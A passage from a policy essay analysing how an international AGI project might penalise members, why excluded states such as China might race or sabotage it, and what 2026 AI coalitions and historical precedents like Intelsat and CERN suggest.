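It is also unclear what would count as an offense in a project that had already admitted China. The members could hardly expel a country for becoming an electoral autocracy while China, a closed autocracy, kept its seat. But they could attach democratic conditions to particular powers. A founder that canceled its elections might remain a member but lose the right to host new computers or hold part of the weights. China would never have had those powers under Forethought's plan, so the rule would treat both countries alike.

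Petropoulos and colleagues propose penalties that increase with the seriousness of the offense, from a temporary loss of votes to restricted access to sensitive technology and finally expulsion for serious breaches, such as transferring technology without permission or deliberately obstructing the laboratory's mission. Graded penalties are easier to use than expulsion alone, because governments may hesitate to impose a punishment that could destroy the project. For AGI, though, restricted access should usually come before the loss of votes. A government suspected of stealing weights can do more harm with another hour of access than with another month of voting, and letting it keep its vote meanwhile gives it a reason to stay and answer the charge.

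### The danger that a member acts first

A government that expects to lose its rights may take what it can while it still has them. Most international organizations require members to give six months to a year's notice before withdrawing. The delay gives everyone time to negotiate, but in an AGI project it would also give a host government time to occupy a data center.

A simple model shows when this becomes tempting. Let *V* be the value of remaining a full member, *R* the value of what a government keeps after suspension, including its chance of returning, and *S* the value of what it could seize now. If *p* is the chance of suspension, the government does better by seizing the assets when

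$$S > (1-p)V + pR$$

Suppose staying in the project is worth 100 to a member, being suspended is worth 10, and the assets it could seize are worth 60. The member would seize them once it thought the chance of suspension was above 44 percent. If a milder penalty with a clear way back raised the value of being suspended to 50, the threshold would rise to 80 percent. Better security has a similar effect. If the member could seize only 30 and being suspended were still worth 10, the threshold would be 78 percent.

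For the United States, the assets it could seize might be worth almost as much as membership. If they were worth 95 and suspension again left it with 10, a 6 percent chance of suspension would be enough to make seizing them the better choice. The other founders would have to be very careful even about discussing a penalty. A weak suspension rule might be safer than a strong one until the project had made its computers and weights harder to seize.

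The project could lower the risk by securing the assets before announcing an accusation. It could cut off access, change the encryption keys and stop all copying while the panel examined the evidence. An innocent member would lose a few days of work. But a government that noticed these preparations might treat them as the start of its expulsion and send in the police. If the project routinely changed its keys and paused access on random days, a government could not tell a drill from the start of a case against it.

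## What excluded authoritarian states do: rival projects and blocs

A government that the members expelled or never let in can accept what the project offers outsiders, try to build AGI first, or try to stop the project from succeeding. Most authoritarian states have no realistic chance of building a frontier system, so the question of a rival project is largely about China.

### When racing pays

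Let $p$ be the chance that an excluded state builds AGI first, $V$ the value of doing so, and $c$ the cost of trying. The project offers it benefits worth $b$ if it stays out of the race, and it puts the chance of actually receiving them at $t$. It does better by racing when

$$pV - c > tb$$

If AGI is worth 100 and an attempt to build it costs 10 with a 20 percent chance of success, racing is worth 10 on average. A state with 30 percent trust in the offer would need promised benefits worth more than 33 to forgo racing. The table shows how this minimum changes, with the cost held at 10.

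| Chance of winning the race | Offer needed at 10% trust | At 30% trust | At 60% trust | At 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 50 | 17 | 8 | 6 |
| 20% | 100 | 33 | 17 | 11 |
| 30% | 200 | 67 | 33 | 22 |

Doubling the state's trust halves the offer needed to keep it out of the race, and so does cutting its chance of winning from 20 to 15 percent. But a state with a good chance of winning and very little trust would want more than AGI itself is worth, so no offer could be enough.

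These numbers leave out the fear of being at the mercy of someone else's AGI. Suppose this would cost the state $L$, and that it would happen if the state either lost the race or accepted a promise that the project then broke. Racing is now better when

$$pV - c + (p - t)L > tb$$

Fear therefore pushes a state towards whichever option it thinks is more likely to protect it. Suppose $L$ is 50 and the state has a 20 percent chance of winning. If its trust in the project is 30 percent, the offer it needs falls from 33 to 17, because it thinks the project is more likely to protect it than its own effort is. If its trust is only 10 percent, the offer it needs rises from 100 to 150.

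Racing may also be less of a burden on China than the example assumes. Chinese companies already train large models to make money, so China would lose something by stopping, and the offer would have to make up for that loss. A government could also take the benefits and race in secret if it thought inspectors would miss the project.

### What MacAskill would offer outsiders

Under MacAskill's plan for Forethought, non-members would be in good standing if they took no part in unapproved frontier training and didn't attack members. They would get cheap but restricted access to models, the right to trade in products made with AI, a share of the equity, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. The draft treaty adds a "fair share of newly-valuable resources" without defining it. Countries not in good standing would get none of this and would lose all AI-related trade.

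For most governments this is a good deal. Eswatini has no chance of building AGI, so any offer is better than racing. China's position is very different. If the prize of 100 stood for all the project's profits, China's part of the reserved equity would be worth about 0.9. In the first example, China would need 10 even if it trusted the project completely. Model access, trade and the promise about sovereignty would have to make up the difference, and the project could withdraw all three.

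The project would also decide which states are in good standing. Under the draft, this counts as a major decision, and the founders have just enough votes to make it alone. An outside government that accepted the deal would be giving its rivals the power to declare that it had broken the terms.

The threat to cut off trade could persuade China if the profits don't. If China would lose 5 from the cutoff, racing would be worth only 5 in the example, and the offer needed at 30 percent trust would fall from 33 to 17. But as AI spread through the economy, "AI-related trade" would come to mean most trade. Germany, Japan and South Korea sell a lot to China and would lose heavily by carrying out the threat, so Chinese leaders might reasonably doubt that they would do it.

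### Why promises are hard to believe after AGI

The political scientist James Fearon explained the underlying problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). When one side expects to become much stronger, it can't credibly promise to keep treating the other side well, because nothing will make it keep the promise once it is stronger. The other side may therefore prefer to fight now.

Suppose the project would lose 20 units by keeping its promises to China, and that before AGI exists, a cheated China could do 40 units of damage by racing, stealing weights or withholding minerals. The project would then keep its promises. Once it has AGI, it can defend itself better and do without Chinese supplies, so the possible damage falls to 5 and the project would come out 15 ahead by breaking them. Chinese leaders can foresee this, so they would discount the offer even if the people making it were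 sincere, since those people might not be in office when the promises have to be kept.

Some governments that gave up weapons in return for promises were later attacked. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in 1994 in return for assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia annexed Crimea 20 years later. Muammar Gaddafi abandoned Libya's weapons programs in 2003. In 2011, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and North Korea's government cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons. NATO intervened because he was attacking his own people, not because he had disarmed, but an autocrat might still conclude that disarming had left him vulnerable.

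The project could make its offer more believable by delivering some benefits early that it can't take back. But the benefits that are hardest to take back, such as chips and model weights, are also the most useful for a rival project. Hosted access is safe to give because the project can cut it off, but an outsider would put little value on it for the same reason. Vaccine factories, power stations and published medical research would be a better compromise, since they would remain useful if relations broke down and do little to help train a model.

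The project could also train the AI itself to honor the promises made to outsiders. MacAskill's draft treaty already includes limits on the AI's goals to keep it from being loyal to any one country, and a similar limit could cover these promises. If alignment worked, this would be a kind of commitment no government has been able to make before. Outsiders would still need to be able to test the model, and a two-thirds vote could remove the limit.

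### Four earlier rivals

People who want authoritarian states inside the project often argue that leaving them out creates rivals. Four cases test this claim.

Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's plan, began in 1964, and the Soviet bloc set up its own organization, Intersputnik, in 1971. The Soviet Union was not really excluded from Intelsat, because it belonged to the International Telecommunication Union, whose members could all join. But votes in Intelsat depended on international telephone traffic, of which the Soviet Union had little, while the United States began with a majority. Intersputnik gave each member country one vote.

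The Soviet Union would have built communications satellites anyway. It launched its first in April 1965, the same month Intelsat launched its first. Intersputnik leased channels on Soviet satellites and stayed small, with fewer than 20 members in the mid-1980s, when Intelsat had more than 100. Both sides paid for some duplicate equipment, and Intersputnik's members had a poorer network, but the harm was modest. The two systems worked together, carrying parallel circuits of the hotline between Washington and Moscow from 1978, and the Soviet Union joined Intelsat in 1991. An AGI project with MacAskill's voting shares would give China much the same reason to stay out as the Soviet Union had in 1964.

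CERN's rival was the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, which 11 communist countries founded in 1956, two years after CERN opened. The institute was partly a response to CERN, but it mostly opened existing Soviet laboratories to allies. Soviet physicists had been running an accelerator at Dubna since 1949. CERN didn't exclude countries for being autocracies, since communist Yugoslavia was a founding member and Spain joined under Franco.

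Dubna became a serious competitor to CERN. Its accelerator was the most powerful in the world from 1957 until CERN's overtook it in late 1959. Duplicating such machines was expensive, but physics probably gained from having two laboratories, and the two soon began exchanging scientists. When CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024, it kept its agreement with Dubna. Neither laboratory could use a discovery to shut the other down, which made their rivalry much safer than one over AGI would be.

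China's exclusion from the International Space Station was more deliberate. The United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada built the station without China, although Chinese officials had said they wanted to take part. Since 2011, American law has barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government without special permission. China launched the core of its own station, Tiangong, in 2021 and finished its basic structure in 2022.

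China approved the plan that led to its Tiangong space station in 1992, before the first part of the International Space Station was launched, so exclusion from the international project did not prompt the plan. Membership might have made a separate station look wasteful, though. Tiangong has about a sixth of the mass of the international station and usually carries three people instead of seven. China had to pay for it alone, and NASA lost a partner that could have shared its costs. When the international station retires, China may have the only government-run station in orbit. It has begun to offer places to other countries, and in 2025 it agreed to train Pakistani astronauts.

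American controls on advanced chips are the closest precedent for excluding a state from an AGI project, because they restrict an input that both sides need. In October 2022 the United States stopped sales to China of the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. China already wanted independence, having set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014. But the controls changed the behavior of Chinese companies, which had preferred to buy the better American products and now had to help develop Chinese ones.

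By August 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making chips for Huawei with a process that the Taiwanese company TSMC had introduced in 2018. US export controls have hurt Chinese developers, and DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his problem was the chip ban, not money. The controls have also hurt American sellers. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter of 2025 after Washington restricted a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market.

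US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China could buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip with a license but was ordering few while it built up its own chip industry. He thought China was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent had a political interest in saying that the controls were working. Still, the low orders suggest that exclusion is hard to undo. Once a government has paid to build its own industry, a renewed offer of the foreign product is worth much less to it. An AGI project that shut China out and planned to invite it later might have the same difficulty.

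In all four cases, the rival's ambitions came before its exclusion. Exclusion seems to have made the efforts larger, more urgent or more separate, and the effect was clearest for chips. But the sample is biased, because it includes only cases where a rival appeared. Dozens of countries had no part in the International Space Station, and only China among them built its own station. It is fairer to say that exclusion creates rivals among states that are already able, and at least half inclined, to compete, which for AGI means China.

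### Clubs of democracies and clubs of autocracies

States tend to join organizations whose members have governments like their own, even when no one excludes them from others. In *Autocratic and Democratic Clubs*, Tallberg and Vikberg found that formal and informal international organizations increasingly divided into mostly democratic and mostly autocratic ones between 1925 and 2010. In 2010, 53 of 214 informal organizations had only democratic members, and nine had only autocratic ones.

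Tallberg and Vikberg tested whether states were choosing to join organizations of their own regime type. They followed each possible pairing of a state and a regional organization over time, controlling for alliances, trade and geography. When a country became a democracy, its chance of joining an all-democratic organization in a given year rose by 0.8 percentage points. When a country became an autocracy, its chance of joining an all-autocratic one rose by 0.3 points. These increases are small, but few states join any particular organization in a given year. A state would need defense alliances with another 73 percent of an organization's members to raise its chance of joining by the same 0.8 points.

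The pattern was stronger during the Cold War, at 1.9 points for new democracies and 0.9 for new autocracies. Tallberg and Vikberg had expected this, because two opposed great powers with different kinds of government each offered states a camp to join. The two leading powers in AI now also have different kinds of government. Tallberg and Vikberg found no sign that states left organizations because the other members had a different regime, so the division happens mainly when states join. An AGI project's initial membership could therefore have a lasting effect.

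A state can join only if it wants to and the members accept it, and this study can't distinguish autocracies that stayed away from those the members refused. Its analysis of joining also covers only organizations with more than 80 percent of their members in one region. But MacAskill's nine founders come from North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific, and organizations that span regions more often have mixed memberships.

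### The AI blocs of late 2026

The existing AI blocs include both autocracies and democracies. The first 29 countries to sign up to China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) included Russia and five other former Soviet republics, all of them autocracies, but also democracies such as Brazil. Ten of the 29 were African and 12 were Asian, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The eight that followed at the end of July were Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, according to 第一财经's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

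The World AI Cooperation Organization's (WAICO) powers look weak. A Chinese state television report, republished by 海口网 as *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), describes it as a platform for exchange that leaves members free to cooperate with anyone else and puts no unnecessary limits on their AI development. Its work is to train people and widen access to AI, match countries' needs with suppliers, and support the UN's role. Nothing in this description would stop a member from also being in good standing with an American-led project.

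Its work on technical standards could matter more in the long run. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body of post-Soviet communications agencies, lists harmonizing standards and making systems work together among the organization's main functions. If dozens of countries built their public services around Chinese models and standards, switching to another supplier would be expensive. China would have ready customers for a rival AGI but not much help in building it, because no other known member has developers close to the frontier.

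The organization also has a political advantage over a project with nine founders, because a body open to everyone makes a small club of rich countries look worse, even if the open body controls nothing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the organization's launch conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

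The United States leads Pax Silica, a coalition that began in December 2025 and focuses on economic security and the AI supply chain. By June 2026 it had 24 member countries, and 35 had endorsed its joint statement on AI, according to The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation*. In November, ten governments signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, against the unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (Combs 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

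V-Dem classifies four of the ten as autocracies: India, Singapore, Qatar and the Emirates. Washington is evidently keeping China out because it is a rival rather than because it is undemocratic. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds chip race* (2026) describes the Gulf states' cooperation as part of an effort to reduce China's advantage.

The Gulf monarchies have little reason to build a rival project while they can get American chips and data centers. They can still hedge by renting out computers to Chinese companies. In mid-November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips in data centers abroad. The American coalition can therefore include autocracies without sharing control with them, by giving them chips and investment on conditions it sets.

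Meanwhile, in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". By November the plans included sharing methods for testing models and a direct alert for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

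Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement is modest, and AsiaOne does not report how either side would check it. The US Commerce Department had announced its new chip restrictions three days before the meeting. The United States is thus trying to lower China's chance of winning a race while also trying, much more cautiously, to build trust between the two countries.

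### Sabotage

An excluded state that can't win the race to AGI may still be able to stop it. This threat is central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state making an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the bid, because they would see it as a threat to their survival. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

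A rival could start by spying, then secretly tamper with training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack a data center's power supply or bomb the building. Hendrycks and his colleagues think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace if states kept data centers away from cities and made clear what would provoke an attack. They also cite the threat as a reason not to run a secret American crash program, since rivals would notice data centers of the necessary size. A coalition's data centers would be at least as large, so rivals would notice them too.

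MacAskill, writing for Forethought, suggests that other countries could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centers or even war to discourage the United States from building AGI alone. He adds that the threats may not need to be very believable if these countries ask only for modest concessions. An excluded China could threaten the coalition he proposes in the same way and ask for a bigger share of the benefits.

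The earlier example can also include sabotage. Suppose an attack has a 40 percent chance of working, would spare the attacker harm worth 50, and would bring retaliation that does harm worth 15. Sabotage is then worth 5 and racing is worth 10, so the state races. Now suppose the project pulls further ahead, which lowers the state's chance of winning to 12 percent but doesn't change the value of sabotage. Racing is then worth only 2, so the state prefers sabotage. At 30 percent trust, an offer would have to be worth 17 to win the state over, instead of the 7 that would be enough if its only alternative were racing.

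An excluded government would have good reasons not to go through with an attack on the project's data centers. Bombing one in Texas would be an act of war against a nuclear power. If the computers were spread among the nine founding countries, as MacAskill proposes, an attacker would also have to strike several countries or leave much of the project running. Taiwan's chip factories, about 100 miles from the Chinese coast, would be an easier target than the data centers, but China depends on those factories too.

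Sabotage also usually only delays a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching. In a race to AGI, however, a delay of several months might be all that a close rival needed. The danger would be greatest if a rival believed that the joint project was weeks from success and that there was no time left to do anything but attack. That belief could be mistaken, so the alert channel between Washington and Beijing would be useful even if the two governments shared nothing else.

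### Whether exclusion buys time for caution

The main reply is that a rival can be too far behind to matter. Forethought argues that countries pooling their resources might get further ahead of their competitors than the United States would alone. With that lead, they could pause during the most dangerous stage of development and would feel less pressure to build risky military systems. MacAskill wants much larger training runs for this reason, and accepts that they would bring AGI sooner.

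Exclusion may spur a rival to work faster, but it may also cut off the rival's access to chips, so whether it lengthens the project's lead depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose a rival starts eight months behind and would otherwise keep pace. If it works 25 percent faster than the leader for two years, it ends up two months behind. If it works 25 percent slower, it ends up 14 months behind, and the project could pause for a year and still be ahead.

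The chip controls suggest that both effects are real but act at different speeds. A shortage of chips slows a developer immediately, while a new chip industry takes a decade or more to build. Exclusion therefore looks better if AGI is close. If AGI is 15 years away, China may have its own chip supply by then, and the project would have lost most of its leverage over China.

Letting China join could end the race, which would give the coalition more time than any lead would. But if China joined and cheated, its secret project would start with what its engineers had learned in the joint project, and the coalition's lead would be much smaller than if China had stayed out. A coalition that didn't trust its inspectors to catch cheating might reasonably prefer a rival it knew was eight months behind to a partner that could be cheating.

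A lead also makes development safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it. In November 2026 Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. A government that thinks this way would find it hard to pause for six months when its engineers asked for more time, because it would see the delay as a loss of security.
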